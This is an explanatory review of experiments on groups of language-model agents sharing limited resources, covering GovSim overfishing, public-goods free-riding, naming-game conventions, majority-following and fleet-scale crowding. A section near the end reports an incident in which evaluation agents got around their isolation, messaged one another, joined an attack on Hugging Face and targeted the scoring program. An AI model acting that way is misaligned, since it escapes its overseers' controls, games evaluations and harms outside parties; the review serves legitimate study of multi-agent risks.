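| Method | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
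|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Predict the others' next actions and respond | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Infer their intentions and complement them | 29.2% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Form and test hypotheses about their strategies | 80.7% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

The figures are the average share of the 12 months that the resource lasted. Only the method that infers intentions did worse than no prediction in every scenario. Its groups used up the river in the first month of all 50 games. Testing hypotheses about the others' strategies helped in all three scenarios, and predicting their next actions clearly helped in the fishery. So the argument may explain why one method failed, but prediction itself did not make agents overfish.

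The same model did far better than any of these figures when Yuan and colleagues prompted it to work out what the shared task required and which part belonged to each agent. Groups then lasted 85% of the 12 months on average, still without talking. A collapse under the ordinary prompt therefore does not prove that the model cannot manage the resource.

Two experiments could separate the explanations further. The first would give an agent a lake to itself. In the test of choosing a catch, the model is still told that four others fish in the same lake, so the results can't distinguish pessimism about them from bad planning. If an agent fishing alone also emptied the lake in the first month, pessimism about others could not be the reason. In the second, an experimenter would ask each agent in the five-agent game, before the first harvest, how much it expects the others to catch. Agents that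 expect the others to take 10 tons each and still take 20 themselves are either trying to get ahead or have misunderstood how the fish regrow. Asking them to predict next month's stock would help show which.

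## What makes the agents hold back from overuse?

Piatti and colleagues kept many groups from emptying GovSim's lake by adding one sentence to each agent's memory: if everyone fishes more than a stated number of tons, the fish population will shrink next month. The program set that number to the sustainable catch per agent, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. They call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same.

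They tried similar sentences in all three scenarios with 14 models. Groups that had room to improve lasted about four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. The extra time averaged 6.0 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution scenario, but models differed widely. The table shows how many months some of the groups lasted without and with the sentence:

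| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Qwen 110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

In eight of the 40 combinations of model and scenario that had room to improve, groups lasted no longer than before.

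Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery test with similar results. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama 3 models collapsed within two months without the sentence but survived every run with it. The two Llama 2 models still emptied the lake in the first month even with the sentence.

### Reasoning like a copy, or reading a number

Suppose an agent at a full lake considers catching 20 tons. If it expects the other four to catch 10 tons each whatever it does, it can predict that the group will take 60 tons and the remaining 40 will grow back to 80. The agent would get 10 extra tons immediately, and all five would share the loss. But if it assumes that all five will make the same choice, it will expect a catch of 20 tons each to empty the lake, and the most it can take without shrinking the stock is 10 tons.

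A superrational player would reason in the second way. For copies of a model, the assumption that everyone will act alike is also a reasonable forecast, because their prompts for the first catch differ only in the names. The moral test doesn't depend on a forecast, since someone can refuse to drop litter because it would be bad if everyone did, even while knowing that most people won't litter.

Asking "what if everyone did this?" doesn't help at the bar or on the roads, where agents need to act differently.

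GovSim's sentence gives agents the answer, so they don't need to do this reasoning. Several results suggest that agents used the stated limit as a target. With the sentence, GPT-4o's average gain in the fishery rose from 71 to 117 tons per agent. A stated limit gives cautious agents a reason to catch more, which a warning about overfishing alone would not. In the replication, every GPT-4o-mini agent gained 120 tons, the total from taking exactly 10 tons a month. With the sentence, Claude 3 Haiku's fishery groups lasted all 12 months and gained 109 tons per agent. These agents probably hadn't worked out the limit themselves, since the model had found it in only 9% of the separate test problems, even with help.

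Llama 3 70B could usually find the limit when asked but rarely used it, so for this model the sentence was probably more a reminder than new information.

Piatti and colleagues did not test the effect of knowing the sustainable catch separately from the effect of reasoning about what would happen if everyone did the same. A researcher could give some groups only the number and ask others only to do the reasoning.

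Yuan and colleagues come closest to the second version with a prompt that asked each agent whether the group's work was already divided, and whether anything one agent took was lost to the others. If so, the agent had to work out separate shares and take the one that matched its label, from A0 to A4. The prompt didn't state the limit. Without talking, groups of Qwen3.5 agents given this prompt lasted 85% of the 12 months.

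When Yuan and colleagues removed the question about whether the work was already divided, survival fell to 58%. They explain that agents then divided the whole stock instead of only the part they could safely harvest. GPT-4o-mini's agents may have done the same. Without the question about what others lose, survival was 68%.

Adding both questions to a prompt that made agents predict one another's catches raised survival only from 32% to 39%. Yuan and colleagues argue that the agents still based their catch on the prediction. At least in this model, then, reasoning about the shared resource can lead agents to hold back without a stated limit, but the prompt has to connect that reasoning to the agent's choice.

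### What talking adds

Piatti and colleagues also removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 110B. Overuse rose by 22%, or by 21% according to the paper's introduction. It is unclear whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. GPT-4o's agents exceeded the limit in 10.8% of their catches when they could talk, so a relative increase would bring that to about 13% and an increase in points to about 33%.

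The test says little about weaker models, whose groups often collapse before the first discussion.

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify each message the agents sent. About 54% were negotiation, such as persuading others or seeking agreement, and 45% shared information or proposed solutions. Only 1% were excuses or punishments. These shares are approximate, because one of the researchers agreed with 72% of the labels in a sample of 100, and the paper's introduction gives 62% for negotiation.

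Agents that had taken too much usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. Nothing enforced the agreements, so they worked only as long as agents chose to keep them.

### A greedy newcomer

To test whether such agreements hold, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish a shared lake for three months and then added a fifth. They prompted it to care only about making money, not about whether the lake had fish in the future, and to be willing to break rules. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch when it arrived but cut back after the others talked to it.

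Across the three scenarios, groups with a newcomer lasted an average of 6.6 months, compared with 9.3 for ordinary groups, and equality fell from 94% to 72%. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from eight of 15 to five, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

All five surviving runs were in the fishery, where no group collapsed. Agents there gained an average of 81 tons. Piatti and colleagues compare this with 109 tons, but that figure matches GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary groups. GPT-4o's ordinary groups gained only 71 tons. If the newcomer groups ran on GPT-4o, the newcomer didn't lower the average catch, though it made the shares less equal. In the pasture, groups lasted 4.4 months on average, so most collapsed soon after the newcomer arrived.

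The comparison is imperfect because the original four agents also had an extra instruction in their prompt, saying that they cared about their village and its people. This may have made them more careful with the resource or more patient with the newcomer.

### Careful and careless models together

Curvo and colleagues tested whether a model that fishes sustainably can restrain one that doesn't. They combined DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini in different proportions:

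| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | All | 12.0 months |
| 4 | 1 | All | 12.0 months |
| 3 | 2 | One in three | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 3 | None | 1.0 months |
| 1 | 4 | None | 1.3 months |
| 0 | 5 | None | 1.0 months |

After the first discussion, GPT-4o-mini agents in the groups with a DeepSeek majority caught less. The DeepSeek agents sometimes took less than the sustainable amount so that the stock could recover. Curvo and colleagues conclude that stronger models can influence weaker ones to cooperate.

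That influence comes too late if the first catch is large enough. Suppose each DeepSeek agent starts with 10 tons and each GPT-4o-mini agent with 20. With k GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock at the start of the second month is

2 × (100 − 50 − 10k) = 100 − 20k

One careless agent leaves the group with 80 tons, and two leave it with 60. Three should leave 40, but groups with three collapsed in the first month, so at least one agent must have taken more than this calculation assumes.

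A careful majority didn't always prevent overfishing either. Groups of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average, and about 69% of their catches exceeded the limit. One careless agent can't account for more than 20% of the catches, so the GPT-4 Turbo agents must have overfished too. All-GPT-4 Turbo groups survived every run, so the presence of a GPT-4o-mini agent seems to have made the others overfish.

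Curvo and colleagues also translated the fishery prompts into Japanese. They thought text from a culture that emphasizes group harmony might make the agents more cooperative, but it didn't. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11, and GPT-4o-mini again collapsed in the first. DeepSeek's agents gained 86 tons, compared with 119 with English prompts, so they became more cautious than they needed to be. The researchers used machine translation and had no native speaker to check it, so this is a weak test of cultural influence.

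Changing the story to one about household trash had a clearer effect. Agents in the household story also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the lake story, but they only sometimes followed through. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from how people share household chores. If so, a familiar story might help copies of a model divide roles as well as show restraint.

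### Friends and enemies

Shen and colleagues varied the relationships between agents in the fishery. Each agent's prompt included scores from −1 to 1 for pairs of agents and an instruction to consider them in every decision. In some groups the scores described attitude, from hostility to affection. In others they described trust, meaning how readily agents followed one another's opinions. All the agents in a group ran on the same model (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B), and each condition had five runs.

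In Shen and colleagues' combined score, which goes up to 100, survival time, survival rate and avoiding over-usage each count for a quarter, and gain and equality for an eighth each. Three agents who split the whole lake equally in the first month would score about 17:

25 × 1/12 + 12.5 × 1/6 + 12.5 × 1 ≈ 17

In groups of three, GPT-4.1 scored 81 to 82 points higher when all relations were positive than when all were negative. That is almost the full range from immediate collapse to a perfect result, so the hostile groups must have collapsed quickly and the friendly ones survived with little over-usage. The difference was 39 to 78 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 37 to 38 for Llama. For Qwen, trust clearly helped, but the results for attitude and influence varied too much to tell whether they helped or hurt.

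Designers can't rely on telling agents they are friends, because the effect varied by model. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 did about as well with no mention of relations as with positive ones, but did worse with hostile ones. Llama often improved with positive relations, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen improved in some versions and got worse in others.

The pattern of relations also mattered. A group of five agents has ten pairs, but Shen and colleagues described the relations between only four of them, arranged as a chain, a star around one agent, or a tree. All the agents could still talk to each other. When Llama agents read that the linked pairs followed each other's opinions, their score rose by 41 points with a chain, 27 with a star and 0.3 with a tree, compared with prompts that left relations out. All three versions had the same number of friendly statements, so the amount of friendly text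 can't explain the difference. Chance might explain part of the difference, since each version had only five runs.

A hostile relation could lead an agent to overfish because it expects the others to do so, or because the prompt tells it to act on its hostility. The scores can't distinguish these explanations.

Telling agents what strategy to follow can have a similarly large effect. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues had 5 to 30 GPT-4o-mini agents run rival economies that shared one environment and could attack each other. Without a strategy in the prompt, some groups found a lasting balance, especially when each agent had few neighbors to compete with. Some groups with explicit strategies exhausted the environment or fought until one agent remained. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed in GovSim's fishery, so a model's restraint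 in one game is poor evidence that it will hold back in others.

### Do reasoning models show more restraint?

In a different game, a public-goods game, several models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than other models. If agents overfish because they don't think ahead, such models should have done better. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of the same model play for 15 rounds without talking. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members.

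If all seven contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens back, compared with the 20 they keep if nobody contributes. But each token an agent contributes returns only

1.6/7 ≈ 0.23

tokens to that agent. Contributing nothing is therefore the most profitable choice in a single round, whatever the others do.

Before contributing, agents also chose between two groups. In one, members could pay a token to give another member a token or take three away from them. The other had no rewards or punishments.

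| Model | Average contribution | Choices to contribute 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning models, shown in the last five rows, all contributed less than the other four models. One o1-mini agent argued that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff because the group it had joined had no way to enforce cooperation. The prompts set no goal, so maximizing its payoff was the agent's own choice.

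This doesn't establish that reasoning causes free-riding. Llama and o1-mini differ in much more than how long they reason. The only comparison within one model points the other way, since o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. But the high-effort version had only one run, as did o1-preview. The high-effort o3-mini agents also earned only 37 tokens a round. If nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished, they would have earned 40, which includes a separate 20-token allowance for rewards and punishments. They probably lost the difference through punishments. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes more cautiously that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

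Contributing tokens in a public-goods game also differs from leaving fish in a lake. Doing nothing is free riding in the public-goods game but perfect restraint at the lake. A single agent can also empty the lake permanently, whereas a free rider can't destroy the next round's tokens.

Selfish agents also have a better reason to hold back in the lake game than in the public-goods game. In a depleted lake, a ton that nobody catches becomes two tons after a month and eight after three. An agent's one-fifth share of eight tons is 1.6, so an agent that leaves a ton can get back more than it gave up, provided the others let the fish grow. In the public-goods game, a contributed token never returns more than 0.23 directly, however patient the agent is. Longer reasoning could therefore lead the same selfish agent to preserve the lake but contribute nothing to the project.

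Evidence from shared resources suggests that agents need more than correct calculations to avoid overuse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested six models in groups where one agent had more power than the rest. All the models were nearly perfect at calculating how the resource would regrow, yet some groups collapsed almost at once. GPT-4o-mini's groups lasted only one or two rounds, even though the model scored 100% on one of the reasoning tests. Survival depended much more on how much the powerful agent took (r = −0.93).

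In the two-road game, turning on reasoning reduced crowding with one GPT model and increased it with another. The equivalent experiment for the lake would run one current model with reasoning on and off, keep everything else the same, and compare catches in the first month, before any agent has heard from the others.

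## How far do the results carry over to real fleets of agents?

The bar, road and lake experiments mostly used between 3 and 50 agents, but companies already run far more. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms, about 600 times as many as in Ezaki and colleagues' two-road experiment.

The count overstates the difference, because agents on one platform don't all need to use the same resource at the same time. If 40 of the 30,000 need the same test server one afternoon, they are playing a 40-player game. But the whole fleet may share other resources, such as the computers that run the model.

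The number of agents also affects how often demand exceeds capacity. Suppose 30,000 agents share a service with room for 18,000, and each uses it independently with probability 0.594. Demand averages 17,820, or 99% of capacity, with a standard deviation of 85, so it exceeds capacity only about 2% of the time. To match that rate, the 100 people at the bar would have to leave ten of the 60 places empty on average. But if a shared message raises every agent's probability to 0.62, average demand rises to 18,600, which is seven standard deviations above capacity. Among 50 agents, the same message would add only about one visitor, which an experimenter would hardly notice.

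A large fleet is therefore easier to manage than a small group if its agents choose independently, and much harder to manage if they tend to make the same choice. We can't work out by arithmetic whether that tendency gets stronger as the number of agents grows, but three studies have varied the size of the group.

### Settling on a word

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents play a naming game, in which they gain by agreeing. The program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

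The groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and did so by round 15 with three of them. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. So copies of a model can establish a convention without a leader and without seeing what the whole group is doing.

Some letters won much more often than others, although all ten work equally well and each should win about one run in ten. The favorites differed between models. The imbalance appeared even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents had no measurable preference when they made their first choice.

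In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how this bias depends on the number of agents. They reduced the game to two words, which leaves only 1,365 possible states for a memory of five encounters. For each state, they recorded the probability that the model would answer with each word. They could then simulate thousands of agents by drawing answers from these probabilities, and checked that the simulations closely matched games with live model calls. They used four models, none of them recent: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

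Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed a few others, and created preferences where individual agents had none. In one reversal, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

The outcome also became more predictable as groups grew. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of three agreed on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. A few lucky matches early on can decide which word wins in a small group, but that luck averages out in a large one, leaving a slight bias in how the model responds to its memories to decide the result. The group size at which this bias decided every run ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two pairs of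 words, however, large groups of Llama agents stopped reaching agreement at all.

A pilot with ten agents could therefore mislead an operator who plans to run a thousand. In the GPT-4o example, more than a quarter of such pilots would settle on a word that the full fleet would almost never choose.

### The pull of the majority

Agents in the naming game see only their own partners' choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent what everyone else had chosen. The agents start evenly split between two meaningless options. At each step, one randomly picked agent reads a list of the others' current choices and chooses again. It has no memory, gets no reward and is not told to agree.

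Let m be the first option's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has chosen it. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option roughly follows the curve

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If β is 0, agents pick either option with equal probability. If β is 1 and 60% of the group has chosen an option, the next agent picks it with a probability of about 60%, so the lead barely holds. If β is 2, that probability is 69%, and the lead grows.

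Complete agreement requires more than this. When everyone has chosen the same option, each agent still picks the other one with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has fewer than one dissenter on average if N × e^(−2β) is below 1, or

β > ½ ln N

Larger groups need a stronger majority force, β, to reach full agreement, but for most models β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that full agreement stops being achievable at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold for full agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. A fleet of 30,000 would need a β of about 5.2.

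This doesn't mean that large fleets are safe from crowding. A group can fail to agree completely and still have nearly everyone on one side. The formula gives the following figures if β stays fixed:

| Majority force β | Largest group that can readily become unanimous | Share on the popular option in a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 93% |
| 2 | 55 | 98% |
| 3 | 403 | 99.7% |

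If 98% of commuters took the same road, the average trip would last about 97 minutes, so the few who didn't would hardly help. The lopsided split disappears only when β falls to 1 or below. β did fall that low for some models, and De Marzo and colleagues stopped enlarging a model's groups once its β was clearly below 1.

The two studies' results on group size seem to conflict, since larger groups agreed more reliably in Flint and colleagues' naming game and less reliably in De Marzo and colleagues' game. Flint and colleagues point out that agents in the two settings can see different things. Deployed agents might be in either position, as those that read a fleet-wide usage figure are more like De Marzo and colleagues' agents, and those that learn from their own dealings with a few others are more like the naming-game players.

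De Marzo and colleagues also had to remove the models' preferences for particular labels. When the options were called "yes" and "no", the models favored "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted, even when the program kept swapping the labels, so the team used meaningless letters instead. Options in real work usually have meaningful names, such as "retry" and "wait", and copies of a model could share a preference for one of them before any agent has seen what the others do.

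### Why agreement helps with names and hurts on roads

In Flint and colleagues' game, a match earns 100 points and a mismatch costs 50. If a share x of the group uses the word A, an agent that also says A expects

100x − 50(1 − x) = 150x − 50

points, and one that says B expects 100 − 150x. The advantage of saying A is the difference, 300(x − ½), so it pays to join the majority, and it pays more as the majority grows.

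If a share x of the commuters takes road A, that road takes 160(x − ½) minutes longer than road B. The result in the naming game also depends on how far a word's share is above one half, but a larger share makes a word more attractive and a road less attractive. Agents that tend to follow the majority therefore succeed in the naming game but would jam the roads. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) similarly contrasts consensus in political decisions, which can be desirable, with trading agents that synchronize and cause a flash crash.

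It is unclear whether a model that follows the majority in one setting also follows it in the other. The music experiment doesn't settle this, because its agents lost nothing by agreeing. A direct test would be to add one sentence to De Marzo and colleagues' prompt saying that agents on the less popular side win. A model that adjusted to this rule should have a negative β.

Even a negative β may not produce an even split if all the agents choose at once. Suppose β is −2 and 60% of the agents are on road A. If one agent at a time sees the current split and chooses again, it will usually choose B, and the group moves towards an even split. If they all choose again together, about 31% choose A in the first round, 82% in the second and 7% in the third, and soon almost the whole group is switching roads every round.

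In the bar and road games, agents choose at the same time, while deployed agents act at different moments. Staggered choices should reduce crowding, but only if the information agents read is fresh. If a usage figure is updated every five minutes, all the agents that read it between updates are in effect choosing at the same time. No published bar or road experiment with language models appears to have compared simultaneous and staggered choices.

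### Queues, limits and retries

At Arthur's bar, everyone has a bad evening if more than 60 people come. Most computer systems avoid this with a queue, which lets in as many requests as the system can handle and makes the rest wait. If three agents all go to a bar with room for one, they all lose under the game's rules, but with a queue one would be served while the other two waited. A scheduler decides which job runs where, so the agents don't have to choose. Both are strong reasons to expect better outcomes than the games suggest, although agents that request a resource too often would still cause long waits.

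A queue can't protect a stock that can run out, however. GovSim already rations the fish when agents ask for too much, and many groups emptied the lake anyway. A shared stock needs a limit on how much each agent may take. A cap of 10 tons a month each would keep five agents in GovSim from exhausting a full lake, whatever they thought of one another. But someone has to know the right limit, and anyone who can open more accounts can get around a cap per account.

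Rejected requests create another crowding problem, because the agents have to decide when to try again. Suppose 1,000 agents contact a service at once and it can handle 100 requests a second. If every rejected agent retries exactly one second later, the service needs ten seconds to serve them all and rejects 4,500 requests in total. If each rejected agent instead waits for a random time of up to ten seconds, about 90 requests arrive each second. The service rejects about 900 requests in the first second and only a few after that, and it finishes roughly a second later than it would with the fixed delay.

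Randomized retries work for the same reason as the random choice of chopstick in Lehmann and Rabin's puzzle, as long as ordinary code picks the waiting time at random. Copies that write their own retry code could lose this benefit if they all choose the same fixed delay.

None of the bar and road experiments includes a queue or randomized retries. The closest thing to either is the fixed adjustment rule in Sun and Li's traffic study. The reasons for using these safeguards with language-model agents therefore come mostly from calculation and ordinary engineering practice.

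They also require somebody who controls the resource. Johnson says agents from different developers compete for charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority. A charging station can take reservations, but a city's chargers may have several operators. A scheduler inside one company can't stop its agents from crowding onto a public road or selling the same stock. The games are more relevant to such resources than to a company's own servers.

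### Names, tasks and memories

Deployed agents usually differ more than players in a game do. Each has some identifier, such as a job number, which should help them spread out. If 30,000 agents had random job numbers and used a service only when their number ended in 0 to 5, about 18,000 would go. The standard deviation would be about 85, the same as if each agent independently went with a 60% chance. A large fleet could manage well without a complete numbered list, as long as the agents adopt the same rule and combine it with something like the date, so that the same agents don't always go. Labels helped GovSim agents whose prompt explained how to use them, but researchers haven't tested bare numbers in a bar or road game.

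Agents are also often given roles. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, agents in fields such as science and finance often work in carefully organized teams. If an operator assigns one agent to write code and another to check it, the two don't need to divide the work themselves. But a thousand identical teams could still all send their code for testing at the same time.

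Agents working on different tasks should often need a shared resource at different times, since an agent that is reading a document doesn't need a test server. The games leave this out because every player wants the same thing in every round. But tasks can also make agents need the resource at the same time, for example if most tasks start at nine in the morning or a faulty update breaks them all at once. No experiment covered here varies the agents' tasks while they share a limited resource.

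Longer memories have not reliably kept agents from converging on the same choice. Ezaki and colleagues gave some warned agents their complete travel history instead of the last five days, and these groups still settled on one road. In the naming game, every agent has its own history of encounters, yet the group ends up using one word. Flint and colleagues identify the accumulation of memories as crucial to how collective bias arises.

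### Real costs

In most of the games, a loss is only a number in the prompt. Real overload wastes money and delays somebody's work, but these losses can change a model's behavior only through its prompt, its training or a person who intervenes. The warned commuters read about their 95-minute trips every day and still did not change their choice. Losses can also fall on the wrong party, as they did when people on the roads gained from the agents' crowding.

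Prices are a more promising way to make costs matter. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and earn or lose money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually specialized, and on several tasks groups of limited agents outperformed a more powerful system working alone. This is evidence that prices can produce a division of labor that the prompts didn't specify. But the agents bid for turns to work on a shared problem, not for places on a road, so the system didn't test crowding. If identical agents bid for places at the bar, they might all bid the same amount, and the auctioneer would still have to draw lots.

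### Talking, and hearing the same thing

Most crowding games don't let agents communicate, while many real fleets do. This could push either way, although discussion did reduce overuse in GovSim.

Some evidence from outside games is encouraging. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem and shared their findings in a common forum. They recovered 97% of the task's performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. The figures don't include nine agents working without a forum, so they don't show how much sharing helped. Research agents also benefit from each other's success, so they have less conflict to resolve than agents deciding whether to go to a crowded bar. Cooperation on real tasks doesn't always go well, as the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents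 Fail at Teamwork* (2026) indicates.

Shared prompts and broadcasts tend to make outcomes worse, and the road game provides direct evidence. In one test, Ezaki and colleagues began with 50 agents that all saw plain travel times. Halfway through, they gave 38 of them the tip and warning instead, and the average trip rose from 71 to 79 minutes. An operator who changes a message for most of a fleet could cause a similar effect without changing the model. In a real fleet, the shared text might be a standard instruction, a status notice or a news report.

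### Copies that found one another

Operators can't always decide whether agents communicate. The best-documented case is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation that was supposed to keep them completely isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack, unrelated to their assigned tasks, on the AI company Hugging Face.

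The agents also organized themselves. One of them noted that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. When it arrived, it had the same task as the agent that had started the exchange, and it chose a name to tell the two apart. Other agents with identical tasks formed teams.

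Identical copies need some difference between them before they can split up work, and these agents created one by naming themselves. Nobody had written the roles into their prompts, and METR reports that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. This is closer to a real division of roles than most of the behavior in the games.

This evidence has several limits. The agents ran on more than one model, so they weren't all copies of the same model. They also shared an objective and weren't competing for a few places, which makes coordination much easier than at the El Farol bar. METR's data cover the agents that joined the exchange, not the many that never did. And because the transcripts were so long, METR's staff had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

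Even so, a game that forbids messages may be a poor model of a fleet whose agents share a computer system. Copies that can communicate might coordinate better than the isolated commuters did, or might together cause harm on a scale that one agent could not, and the OpenAI agents did both.

### Recognizing the game

A language model was probably trained on texts about the El Farol bar, the tragedy of the commons and Hofstadter's essays, and recognizing the puzzle could bias its behavior in either direction. It may repeat the textbook answer, which could make it look wiser in an experiment than it would be in real use. It might also recall that defection is the standard answer and act more selfishly than usual.

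Researchers have barely tested whether the results carry over to real fleets. Ezaki and colleagues gave the roads invented names, and the warned agents crowded as before, but anyone who knew congestion games would still recognize one. The household-trash version of GovSim doesn't settle the question either, because it changed the task as well as the story. A better test would hide the same payoffs in routine work, for example by having agents decide when to run a backup.

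Agents may also behave differently because they know someone is testing them. Much of the activity that METR investigated targeted the program that scored the evaluation, and agents in ordinary deployment wouldn't face such a program.

### Are the games too artificial?

Even if every result is correct, there are reasons to doubt that the results matter for deployment. The players only choose between two options. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, there is no reward or better choice, and Giordano De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. Real operators have schedulers, and an engineer who saw 96% of the traffic on one of two servers would step in long before round 100. The results also change with a model's reasoning setting or one sentence of the prompt, so a finding about commuters may not hold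 for charging stations.

Defenders of the games reply that they reveal failures that tests of single agents miss. An agent that avoids a road because others may rush to it has given a sensible answer, and a reviewer who read only that answer would approve it. The jam appears only when 50 agents give the same answer at once. Ezaki and colleagues therefore recommend testing populations, and Flint and colleagues warn that tests at one population size can overlook risks that appear only at another. De Marzo also told ScienceAlert about newer work in which groups of individually aligned agents settled into misaligned states through conformity alone. Reversing the conditions that caused the shift didn't simply undo it.

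This reply needs refining, because researchers can sometimes find a group failure by testing a single model. Flint and colleagues predicted the behavior of thousands of agents by questioning one model about 1,365 situations. Similarly, someone who sent the warned commuter's prompt to a single model a thousand times would have gotten the same road in nearly every answer. Ordinary single-agent tests leave out the next step, which is to work out what happens when all these answers are carried out together. Testing a single model this way fails once agents write to each other freely, because researchers can't list every message an agent might receive.

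The skeptic is probably right that an operator can't use the games to predict how often a particular fleet will overload its servers. The results' sensitivity to wording is a weaker objection, because deployed agents also read prompts and notices, and small changes in those could matter just as much. The main disagreement is over whether deployed agents ordinarily differ enough to keep them from crowding onto the same resource without a safeguard.

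An experiment could settle that. A thousand coding agents running the same model would each work on a different real task and send their tests to one of two identical groups of servers. Jobs would take longer as more agents arrived at a group. The agents would see no notice, a notice naming the less busy group, or the same notice with a warning that others may switch. Before the experiment, the researchers would test the model in the two-road game and publish a prediction for each notice. They would do this for several models, including some that jam the roads when warned and some that don't.

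The researchers would run each version in three ways:

- All agents have the same task and choose their own servers.
- Agents have different tasks and choose their own servers.
- Agents have different tasks, and a scheduler assigns the servers.

They would repeat everything with groups of 10, 100 and 1,000, with at least ten runs of each combination, because agents in the same run influence one another, so they don't count as separate observations. They would also check for unplanned messages between agents. The main result would be the share of jobs on the busier servers, compared with what coin tosses would produce.

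If the models that jam the roads also jam the servers when their tasks differ, the games are a useful warning about deployment. If they jam the servers only when all the agents have the same task, the skeptic is right that real work supplies the variety that the games remove. The runs with a scheduler would show whether crowding matters in practice for a company that controls its own servers. The runs without one would be the better guide for roads, markets and other resources that no single operator controls.
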